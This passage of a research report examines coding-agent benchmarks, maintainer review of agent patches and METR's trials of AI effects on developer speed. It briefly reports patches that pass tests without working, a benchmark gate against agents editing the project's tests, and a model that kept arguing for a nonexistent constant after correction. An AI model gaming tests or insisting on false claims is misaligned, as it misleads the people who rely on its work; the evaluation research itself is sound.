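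The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without really working. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the acceptance rate, though many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Opus 4 was in quality.

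Only the complaints about project standards clearly concern unwritten rules. A competent outsider could have found the bugs that the tests missed, so part of the 24-point gap comes from incomplete tests and has little to do with context.

About half of the passing patches in the 2026 study were acceptable, compared with none of the four in the 2025 study, but the 2026 tasks were much smaller. The human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines in 2026 and more than 500 in 2025. A longer change gives an agent more opportunities to break a convention, and the probabilities of following each one multiply, as they do for hidden choices. If its mistakes were independent, an agent that follows each convention 90% of the time would follow ten conventions only 35% of the time.

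### Tests that reject working code

Tests can also be too strict, in which case a benchmark score understates what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour that the issue didn't describe.

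One example comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task was to make its diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In an example from sympy, the merged pull request fixed three bugs in one function. The tests cover all three, but the benchmark's task description includes only one.

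However skilled an agent is, it can't work out that its function should be called get_annotation, but it may have memorized the name in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Its training data evidently covered the project's later history, including the maintainers' eventual decision, which even an insider might not have known when the issue was written.

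The flawed tasks in the audit make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10%. METR's study seems to point the other way. Maintainers in that study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

OpenAI and METR examined different questions, which helps reconcile their findings. OpenAI's reviewers checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, and they looked at tasks that a model often failed. METR asked whether maintainers would have merged the particular patches that failed, and a patch can fail an unfair test and also be bad. METR's rate of one issue in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Still, correcting for the observed rate hardly changed METR's results, so overly strict tests probably don't cancel out the gap on those three projects.

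OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice after a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. Engineers considered lax tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%.

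The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. The score could therefore be too high for some tasks and too low for others.

OpenAI attributes many of these faults to the tasks' origins. People wrote the issues and pull requests for one another, often during long exchanges, and the tests were meant to check one particular change. The second audit gave its investigating agents access to each repository so they could tell ambiguities that the surrounding code would resolve from details they couldn't find by searching. Tests taken from an old pull request can depend on either, and the pass rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

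### Grading by the people who know the code

Two benchmarks from 2026 replace inherited tests with criteria written by engineers who know the project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, for which maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Lu and Pan work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people judge such agents. The company keeps the tasks private so that models can't be trained on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the grading.

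FrontierCode adds several less common checks to ordinary tests. It runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault. It can limit which files a patch changes and how many lines it adds. If a working solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model can adapt the tests to fit, which should prevent failures like the one over get_annotation. A language model also assesses style and design against the maintainer's criteria.

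In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function called LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. Users would see the right text, but if somebody later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its output, only the first line would go to the new place. Under the task's grading criteria, this is a reason to refuse the merge, so the patch scores zero.

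Tests of the program's current behaviour could not catch that fault, but an experienced C++ programmer who had never seen the project might. The failure therefore looks more like poor judgment than missing context.

Lu and colleagues report that their benchmark has 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but in one place they say the figure covers false positives and in another they say it covers all misclassifications. When they launched the benchmark in June, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

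Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October, with larger changes and 43% more criteria that can block a merge. It puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and existing code. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part nearby has the same bug, a thorough agent would fix both.

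*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with 100 tasks from 87 projects. The researchers work for Toptal, a network of freelance engineers, and members of the network wrote the tasks. The median request is only 148 words long, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Task authors may rely on a repository's unwritten conventions only if an agent could discover them, and may not rely on facts that appear nowhere in the repository.

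An ExpertCrowd grader adds up weighted criteria and then applies two kinds of limit. If the agent fails a "blocker", its score is capped. With a cap of 0.60, for example, an attempt that scored 0.85 on the weighted criteria would drop to 0.60. If the agent fails a "gate", for instance by editing the project's own tests, its score is zero.

Three current models appear in the published results of both companies:

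| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | ExpertCrowd-SWE, average score | ExpertCrowd-SWE, runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 32.5% | 3.0% |

FrontierCode gives an attempt zero if it fails any blocking criterion, so Opus 5.5's average of 45.5% implies that it cleared every blocking criterion in at least 45.5% of its attempts. If those successful attempts earned 80% of the available credit on average, they made up about 57% of all attempts. ExpertCrowd, by contrast, gives partial credit to unfinished work, so the same model can average 67.3% while completing only about a quarter of its runs perfectly.

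FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its review often found edge cases the original had missed. Some merged human patches might therefore fail. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches they saw, so it would be useful to know how human contributors score under FrontierCode's rubric.

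ExpertCrowd's scores depend less on house style than its rules suggest. Opus 5.5 lost only 3.7 points to the blockers and gates. It lost the other 29 on the weighted criteria, most of which check the software's behavior through its public interface. Criteria judged by a language model, which cover issues a reviewer might notice, carry less than 1% of the total weight. Vrdoljak and colleagues also chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so Opus 5.5's full-credit rate of 26.6% isn't an estimate of how often it would finish an ordinary change correctly.

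### What the agents lacked

METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems it found. The 2025 prompt, for example, had no instructions about documentation, and 11 of the 13 attempts that needed documentation had problems with it. But the prompt did include an instruction to run any linting steps in the repository, and 11 of the 15 attempts by the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent still had formatting, linting or typing errors.

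FrontierCode goes further by including the project's guidelines on testing, linting and style in every prompt, but guidelines can't cover every bad design. Opus 4.8 had such guidelines when it split the long warning in two, but they covered building, formatting and testing, and contained no advice against making that change.

Each of these observations covers a single condition, so they can't show how much the guidelines helped. Gloaguen and colleagues compared conditions in their AGENTS.md experiment, but they judged the results by tests. An experiment that varied the instructions and had maintainers review the patches blind would be much more informative.

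Context that an agent could not have found by searching probably explains little of the gap in these studies, because the researchers mostly excluded it. METR chose issues for its first study that it thought needed no private knowledge, and ExpertCrowd forbids tasks that depend on it. The results therefore concern standards that an agent could have worked out from the repository. They don't show how well agents would do at a company where the important decisions were never written down.

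Differences between models suggest that working out those standards is partly a skill. In METR's second study, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. Both models worked on the same issues in the same repositories with the same harness, so if missing information were the whole explanation, the maintainers should have had similar complaints about both.

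The newer benchmarks show the same pattern. Four models, including Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored within 0.9 percentage points of one another on DeepSWE, whose graders check only whether the software works, but were spread over 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Vrdoljak and colleagues treat the comparison as only indicative, because the benchmarks differ in their tasks, harnesses and scoring. DeepSeek's model also scored 24.6 points lower on FrontierCode 2.0 than on 1.1, while Opus 5.5 scored only 9.1 points lower. However, version 2.0 has larger tasks as well as stricter standards.

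If meeting maintainers' standards is a skill, training might improve it. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for passing tests doesn't directly encourage it to write documentation or reuse existing functions. METR suggests that language models could judge such qualities well enough to supply the missing reward, which would make the gap less of a fundamental barrier. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that these standards will matter less once agents maintain the code themselves, because they seem generally useful as projects grow.

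A patch that can't be merged may still save a maintainer time. METR estimates that a maintainer would need an average of 42 minutes to repair the agent's attempt, compared with 78 minutes to do the task alone. That would save 36 minutes per task, even though none of the 15 attempts was acceptable. But this doesn't count the time spent writing the prompt, waiting for the agent and reading its output. METR offers the study as a partial explanation of why AI tools slowed developers down in its 2025 trial. On these figures, a slowdown would require the uncounted work to take more than 36 minutes per task.

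## METR's 2025 trial with developers on their own repositories

METR's 36-minute figure leaves out the time spent prompting, waiting and reading. Timing whole tasks, some with AI and some without, is the simplest way to include it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that did this between February and June 2025. Experienced developers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they could use AI.

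The result surprised nearly everyone involved, including the developers, who thought AI had made them faster. It applies to the tools of early 2025, which are now well out of date. It is relevant to the role of context because these developers already knew almost everything about their repositories that an outsider would have to find out.

### Real issues and a coin flip

The 16 developers had worked on their repositories for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) each. The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, the Haskell compiler GHC, and the two projects from METR's small comparison of tests with manual review, stdlib-js and hypothesis.

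Each developer listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, and tried to keep each issue to two hours or less. They forecast how long every issue would take with AI and without it. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each issue to decide whether the developer could use AI. Developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

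One stdlib-js issue involved a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned an extra sentence for every extra exclamation mark. The developer estimated that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The issue was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, usually with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for the Cursor subscriptions and gave each developer a short live training session. When AI was not allowed, developers could still use search engines.

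METR paid developers $150 an hour. Finished work went through each project's usual review, and developers reported the active time they spent before and after it. The reported time was therefore meant to cover everything needed to get a change merged, including the documentation and style fixes that a test suite doesn't check.

Choosing the issues in advance also made the outcome measure harder to distort. Some earlier trials counted lines of code or pull requests, but AI can increase both without getting more work done, for instance by writing wordier code.

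### Why a raw difference of 34% became 19%

The average completion time was 34% longer with AI allowed than without it. But by chance, the issues in the AI group were somewhat harder. Before the coin flip, developers had forecast that those issues would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others.

Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

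T is the time an issue took, and F is the developer's forecast of its time without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. β is the difference in log T between issues with and without AI allowed that had the same forecast, so the proportional change in completion time is e^β − 1. A β of 0.174 means a 19% increase.

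METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%. The interval extends further above 19% than below because it is symmetric for β, and converting β to a percentage stretches the upper end.

The difference in forecasts explains only part of the drop from 34%, since dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, or +22%. The rest probably comes from the logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very long issues. The median forecasts in the two groups were almost identical, so a few long issues may also have caused much of the imbalance.

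The main interval only just excludes zero. One alternative method resamples the developers as well as their issues, to allow for the possibility that another 16 developers would have behaved differently. It gives a somewhat wider interval, which may well include zero.

### Forecasts that had the wrong sign

| Forecast or result | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the work | −24% |
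| Developers, after the trial | −20% |
| 34 economists | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

The experts read a description of the trial before they answered, and METR offered to pay them for accuracy. Becker and colleagues report that three quarters of the economists expected AI to cut completion time by at least 26%. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown, but at least one economist forecast an 82% increase in completion time, which was more than the trial found.

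The developers' forecasts were reasonably good in general, correlating with actual times at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. They also had some idea of which issues AI suited. AI did not slow them down on issues where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. So they ranked the issues fairly sensibly but overestimated how much AI would help overall.

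In a post about how it presented the trial, METR (2025) says it considered emphasising this error instead of the slowdown, because the evidence for the error is stronger. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.079 for β, which puts the measured effect 2.2 standard errors from zero and about five from the developers' own estimate after the trial. Developers' belief that AI saved them time is therefore weak evidence that it did.

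### Where the time went

Most developers recorded their screens, and METR had people label 143 hours of the recordings, or 29% of the total working time. METR then removed recordings that were broken, showed cheating or disagreed with the reported time, which left 84 hours covering 74 issues.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle for slightly longer. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%.

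If a job takes 19% longer, the extra time is 16% of the new total (0.19 divided by 1.19). Reviewing and waiting alone took up 13%. AI evidently didn't save enough time on writing and searching to offset this time and the time spent prompting or idle.

These shares are approximate because METR started with the shorter recordings and developers often didn't record small changes after a review. Developers' habits also differed. One went on Twitter while waiting, and another never waited more than about 20 seconds.

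### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed and six probably didn't, and found the evidence on the other ten unclear. They describe this analysis as speculative because 246 issues are too few to compare many subgroups reliably.

Over-optimism, the first of the five causes, can explain why developers kept using AI when it was slowing them down. Nobody had to use it, so developers who noticed the problem could have stopped, and the slowdown should then have been close to zero. Becker and colleagues look to the other four causes to explain why AI failed to save time in the first place, which over-optimism can't explain.

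One factor is that the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, and a rejected change still takes time to read and perhaps to test. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then threw the code away and started again by hand. Every developer reported having to modify the code they accepted, and 56% often made major changes.

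**Familiarity.** In the second half of the trial, developers also rated in advance how much experience they had with each issue's type of task. AI slowed them down more on the types they knew well and on issues they could finish without looking anything up. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence that familiarity mattered.

The developers' comments fit the ratings. One who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as before a commit) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me" about a specialised part of the code with a dedicated maintainer.

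However, the ratings apply to types of task. Somebody can be an expert at writing a certain kind of test in any project, so the ratings mix general skill with knowledge of the repository. AI also sometimes helped developers understand the repository. When one developer asked Cursor how the project tested deprecations (features due for removal), it found a helper function that the developer hadn't known about.

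**Repository size.** Developers also thought that AI did worse in large, complicated code. One reported that it made odd changes elsewhere in the program, which took time to find and remove. Another watched the tool edit random parts of a long file. Becker and colleagues suggest that the size and age of the repositories partly explain why their result differs from earlier trials on smaller, newer projects. This is plausible, but those trials also differed in many other ways. A model can also make mistakes in a long file that contains all the relevant information, which would be a failure of skill rather than a lack of context.

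The last cause, implicit context, comes closest to what this report means by context. Developers often relied on undocumented knowledge, and several said that AI lacked it. One compared AI to a new contributor and complained that it put edits in the wrong place. Another said that the developers knew what data the code would have to handle but the model didn't. The model couldn't tell that a particular line had to stay because of "this weird case of backwards compatibility", and the developer found such things very hard to explain in a prompt.

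The surrounding code shows where similar things go, so it's probably possible to work out the right place for an edit. Users' input data, however, may not appear anywhere in the repository. The awkward line seems to depend on the kind of knowledge that Naur thought went beyond the documents.

The trial didn't measure how much undocumented knowledge each issue required, so this part of the explanation relies on developers' remarks. Becker and colleagues often asked developers leading questions to investigate early hypotheses, and they acknowledge that this could have biased their answers.

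### Help for somebody who already knows the code

The trial measured whether AI help made developers faster on repositories they already knew, with their speed without AI as the baseline. It did not test whether AI could do the work alone, so the result does not show that AI cannot do real work.

That standard greatly affects the measured change in completion time. The issue from METR's internal repository took a maintainer 20 minutes and an outsider 113 minutes. If anyone could finish it in 40 minutes with an agent's help, the maintainer's time would rise by 100% and the outsider's would fall by 65%, even though the agent was equally capable in both cases.

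A slowdown for developers who know a repository well is therefore compatible with large time savings for newcomers. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with substantial speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, but the trial didn't test either. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, asks for a version with engineers in codebases they don't know.

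The slowdown is also easier to reconcile with AI's benchmark results than it first appears. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, measured against people without context, while the issues in the trial took insiders about two hours. If an outsider would need an extra 80 minutes, as on METR's internal issues, the time-horizon formula (with β = 0.6, as before) predicts that the model would complete about 26% of such issues by itself. If an outsider would need five times as long as an insider, the prediction is 12%. The model may still save time on parts of an issue, but it isn't surprising that an expert would spend a lot of effort correcting its work.

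METR still sees some tension between the two findings, and part of it may be real. Project standards and missing context could make an agent even less useful than these predictions suggest.

METR randomized only access to AI, so the trial can't show how much the effect of AI depended on the developers' inside knowledge or on the size and maturity of the repositories. All the developers were insiders and nearly all the repositories were large and mature, so no comparison group lacked those features. The developers themselves sorted issues into familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and differences between the two groups may have other causes. Familiar tasks might be more routine, for example.

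METR could have tested the effect of context by asking maintainers to write a short briefing for every issue and giving it to the AI on a random half of the AI-allowed issues. If the slowdown had been smaller on those, missing information would be the likely reason for the difference. METR would also have needed to count the time spent writing the briefing, since a maintainer who can fix a bug in 20 minutes won't want to spend 15 explaining it.

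### One maintainer's weekends

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers, later published an account of taking part. He has run jsdom since 2012 and is its only active maintainer. The project reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has just over a million lines of code. Over about a month of weekends, he spent 31 hours on 19 pieces of work, nine of them with AI allowed.

Two of the tasks with AI took much longer than he had estimated. Finding out why some tests ran slowly took just over four hours instead of 30 minutes, and writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of one hour. But he also misjudged tasks without AI, including one that took 6 minutes instead of 20 and another that took 90 minutes instead of 60. He thinks the statistics are a better guide than any of these cases.

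The batch of tests is an example of an agent failing to use context it could have found. The project's tests follow simple conventions, such as linking to the issue they cover and reproducing the reported bug exactly. Neighbouring folders were full of examples, but the models didn't pick up the conventions, so Denicola had to keep checking their work and adding to the prompt.

Eventually, with a refined prompt, the agent wrote three or four tests in a row that needed no changes. Then it would start behaving bizarrely, possibly because the session had grown too long, and he had to open a new one and paste the prompt again. Writing the conventions down helped, but it took him time and the benefit was temporary.

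Other failures did not come from a lack of inside knowledge. Web standards are public and very precise, and Denicola expected models to translate them into code easily, but they tended to write from memory, which was often out of date. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to add a numbered constant for a newer kind of style rule because older kinds had one. The standard contains no such constant, and the model kept arguing for it after Denicola objected.

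He considered writing a permanent set of rules for the agent but doubted that it would save enough time over nine issues to justify the effort. His doubt seems reasonable, because if the rules took two hours to write and saved ten minutes per issue, he would need 12 issues to make up the time. A team that used agents every day would get through 12 issues quickly, so a short trial probably understates the value of writing context down.

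Denicola found some repetitive work more fun with AI because getting the agent to do it all became a sort of game, but he didn't think it was faster. Other developers had mixed views on whether AI made work easier. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some may still have believed it saved time, but they may also have been willing to work a little more slowly if they enjoyed the work more.

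### Checks on the result

Several objections concern the way METR measured time or handled missing data. Becker and colleagues reran the analysis to test them.

| Analysis | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Main result | +19% |
| Without 25 early issues that METR randomized by a different method | +20% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | +24% |
| Length of screen recordings in place of reported time | +25% |
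| Only developers who completed all the issues they had committed to | +21% |
| Only developers who completed all their no-AI issues | +42% |
| Extreme assumptions about review time on 27 unreviewed issues | +14% or +23% |

Reported times seem accurate enough, since on the issues with usable recordings they give a slowdown of 24%, almost the same as the recordings do. Developers paid by the hour had little reason to hurry, but this applied equally to both groups. The 42% figure shows how much the estimate can change when a few people leave the sample. None of these checks turns the slowdown into a speedup.

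The small number of developers is harder to address. METR estimates that AI slowed down 12 of the 16. If AI were equally likely to help or hinder each person, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 13. Some individual estimates are also very rough. For example, one developer completed only two issues. The developers also weren't a random sample. People who depended on AI may have been unwilling to give it up for half their work, which would have left the trial with less enthusiastic and perhaps less skilled AI users.

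The most common objection is probably that the developers were inexperienced with the tools. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Willison (2025) suspects that the trial mainly captured how learning to work with AI slows developers down. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied in a comment that Willison quotes that developers in earlier trials had similar or less experience with their tools and still got faster.

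The trial's data give little support to the objection that inexperience with the tools caused the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding each developer's first eight AI-allowed issues made no clear difference, so there was no sign of quick improvement. Denicola, who had hardly used agents before, found the basics easy to learn and doubts that inexperience explains much of the slowdown.

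Developers might still learn to work faster with AI over a longer period. At first, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. Then a second developer wrote to say that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including them reduces the speedup for experienced users to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to settle the question, and heavy users might also get worse at working without AI, which would make the tool look more helpful than it is.

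Developers could do their assigned issues in any order. If they did the no-AI issues while fresh and left the AI-allowed issues for the evening, the AI-allowed issues would have taken longer for reasons unrelated to AI. No developer reported doing this, but METR didn't observe their whole working day and can't rule it out.

Another possible explanation for the slowdown is that developers did more work when AI was allowed. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, although chance could explain the difference (p = 0.16), and more code isn't necessarily better. Some said they made extra improvements because AI made them seem easy. But these developers slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if the extra work caused the slowdown.

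The issues were also short. Developers broke up larger jobs to fit the two-hour guideline, and one described the selection as normal work "sampled from the small end". Reviewing other people's code and discussing designs didn't count. Small, clearly defined issues ought to suit AI, but they suit an expert too, so METR can't tell which way this pushed the result. Longer jobs might have left more room for AI to help but would probably also have involved more decisions that depend on context.

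The age of the models limits what the trial can show about current AI, though this isn't a flaw in the trial. Developers mostly used leading models of the time and completed most of the issues in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out. They generally worked with one agent at a time and let it generate only a few thousand tokens. Denicola said afterwards that he would now write detailed descriptions of all nine AI-allowed issues and give them to several agents at once, so that he could review one agent's work while another was stuck.

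Newer models should be more reliable and better at searching large repositories. That would weaken two of the five causes but do little about undocumented knowledge. Becker and colleagues expected that better systems could speed up even these developers. By early 2026, METR thought AI probably helped developers more than it had a year earlier, but selection effects made its follow-up trial too unreliable to measure the increase.

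## Other trials of AI assistance, before and since

METR's 2025 trial included only developers who already knew the projects they worked on. Other trials have used very different work, from a toy program that any JavaScript programmer could write to ordinary jobs at large companies. Comparing the trials gives only rough evidence of whether AI helps more when the work needs less context, because the tools, people and measurements also differed.

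As before, a minus sign means people finished sooner with AI. Gains in output need converting to changes in time. Someone who gets 26% more done per hour spends 1/1.26 as long on each job, a change of −21%.

### A web server from scratch

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial from May and June 2022 in which 95 freelance programmers each had to write a toy web server in JavaScript. Of these, 45 were randomly chosen to get GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as the programmer typed. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

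The instructions specified the task in detail. They listed the exact status code to return for a missing file, an invalid request or an unsupported method, and linked to a reference page. Participants did not need to handle real network traffic. They could see all twelve tests and run them as often as they liked, and timing ended when a version passed all twelve.

Thirty-five people in each group finished, averaging 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a 56% reduction (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, though chance could explain that difference (p = 0.06).

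The task required JavaScript and careful reading, but no knowledge of any particular project. If a programmer had to guess, the tests showed at once whether the guess was right. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 after two and a half hours, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. These conditions were probably close to ideal for Copilot. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain.

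Participants guessed that Copilot raised their productivity by 35% on average, which was too low. METR's developers overestimated how much AI helped them, so people can misjudge these tools in either direction.

### An unfamiliar change at Google

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, started from that web server task and looked for one closer to normal work at Google. They tested 96 of the company's engineers in the summer of 2024. Half could use three AI features in Google's own code editor that completed code, adjusted pasted code, and made edits from a written request.

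The engineers started from an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, and had to add a service that logged messages from a fictional product. They didn't know the code, but they had all worked at Google for at least a year and knew its tools. The instructions specified the log format, and the task ended when all the tests passed.

Engineers took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without. By chance, the AI group had more people who coded for at least five hours a day (44% against 28%), and these people were faster anyway. After adjusting for this and for seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI reduced the time taken by 21%. The interval runs from about a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so it includes zero.

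The task therefore needed some context that a freelancer would lack, but Google's engineers already had most of it and could find the rest by searching. They also rated their own expertise in Google's logging systems, and those ratings had no detectable relation to how long the task took. Paradis and colleagues didn't test whether AI helped the experts more or less than the others, which would have been the most useful comparison here.

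They think the gap between their result and the −56% comes mostly from the participants, since freelancers vary more in skill than Google's staff. That explanation could well be right, and it doesn't depend on context.

### Ordinary jobs at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, which MIT Sloan describes as an electronics manufacturer. The companies gave a random subset of developers early access to Copilot and let everyone carry on with their usual work. According to the study's registry entry (Peng, 2024), the intervention ran from September 2022 to May 2023, and the main outcomes were counts of pull requests, commits and builds.

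The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* covers 4,867 developers at three companies. Those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the interval is roughly 6% to 46%. If developers worked the same hours on tasks of the same size, those with Copilot took 21% less time per task, with a range of 6% to 32%. The results also varied between the companies.

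These people were working in the full context of their own jobs, yet they seem to have gained about as much from AI as the engineers did on Google's set task. This counts against a simple rule that AI stops helping once work needs inside knowledge.

The assumption about task size may be wrong, however. Copilot might lead a developer to submit more and smaller pull requests, and each pull request also creates work for its reviewer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared changes at earlier and later adopters of AI among 718 firms. The firms weren't randomized. Coding productivity rose, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. Reviewers need to know the project, so insiders' extra reviewing may offset some of the time that the writers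 save.

The benefits in the company experiments also depended on experience. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes the results more strongly, saying that senior developers who knew their codebase had little or no measurable gain. But seniority brings general skill and set habits as well as knowledge of the code. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more from AI, though the difference was far from significant.

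| Trial | Knowledge the work needed | Work counted as done when | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | JavaScript | All tests passed | −56% |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's tools and standards, but not the code itself | All tests passed | −21% |
| Cui and colleagues | Whatever the developer's job required | Not timed; output counted | −21% (converted) |
| Becker and colleagues | Years of work on the repository | Change had been through review | +19% |

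The most self-contained task has the largest gain and the most context-heavy work has a slowdown, as one would expect if context mattered. Better tools can't explain this pattern, because the tools improved between 2022 and 2025, which should have made the later results better. But the results in the last column could also depend on the standard for finished work in the third. Programmers in the first two trials could stop as soon as the tests passed, while METR's developers had to satisfy a reviewer.

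Four trials could also differ this much just because they studied different populations. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates that repeats of METR's 2025 trial with the same AI might find anything from −55% to +193%, if the effect of AI varied between populations as much as the effects in medical and economic trials do. The first result in the table is right at the edge of that range, and the others fall inside it.

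Studies often measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 markers of productivity in the research they reviewed, and a typical study uses five of them. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple statement that ignores the setting.

### Old code and new code

A few studies had people work in existing code they didn't know. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), ten undergraduates added features to an old web application, with and without Copilot. With Copilot, they spent 11% less time writing code by hand and 12% less time searching the web. Ten students are weak evidence about professionals, but the drop in searching suggests that Copilot supplied some of what newcomers would otherwise look up.

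In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), people working in existing code did better with Copilot, but their success didn't reliably show that they understood the code they had changed. The tasks were small and bounded, which may have let them get by without understanding much. On a project that someone will maintain for years, this lack of understanding might slow them down later, as Naur would have expected.

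*Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether AI assistance makes code harder for other developers to extend later. On the first task, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter for developers using AI. Other developers then extended the resulting code without AI, taking a median of 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 for the rest. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a separate Bayesian analysis slightly favoured the opposite result, that AI-assisted code was harder to extend. The experiment was too small to settle the question.

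None of these directly compares new projects with old ones. *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025) has nearly the right design. Its participants created codebases and edited existing ones, and did short and long tasks. But they rated the generated code from 1 to 5, and a rating can't measure how much time the AI saved.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that coding agents sped up development only in settings that were new to AI, while code complexity and warnings rose everywhere. Whether a setting is new to AI depends on what the team used before, so even a twenty-year-old project can be new to AI. *Faster but Not Wiser* cites a related finding that projects that adopted an AI coding tool gained speed for only the first two months but kept the added complexity. If that is typical, short trials could overstate the lasting benefit.

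### METR's second trial

METR started a larger version of its trial in August 2025, when newer tools and agents such as Claude Code and Codex were in wide use. It published the results in February (METR 2026). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. As before, the developers chose their own tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

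| Developers | Change in completion time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
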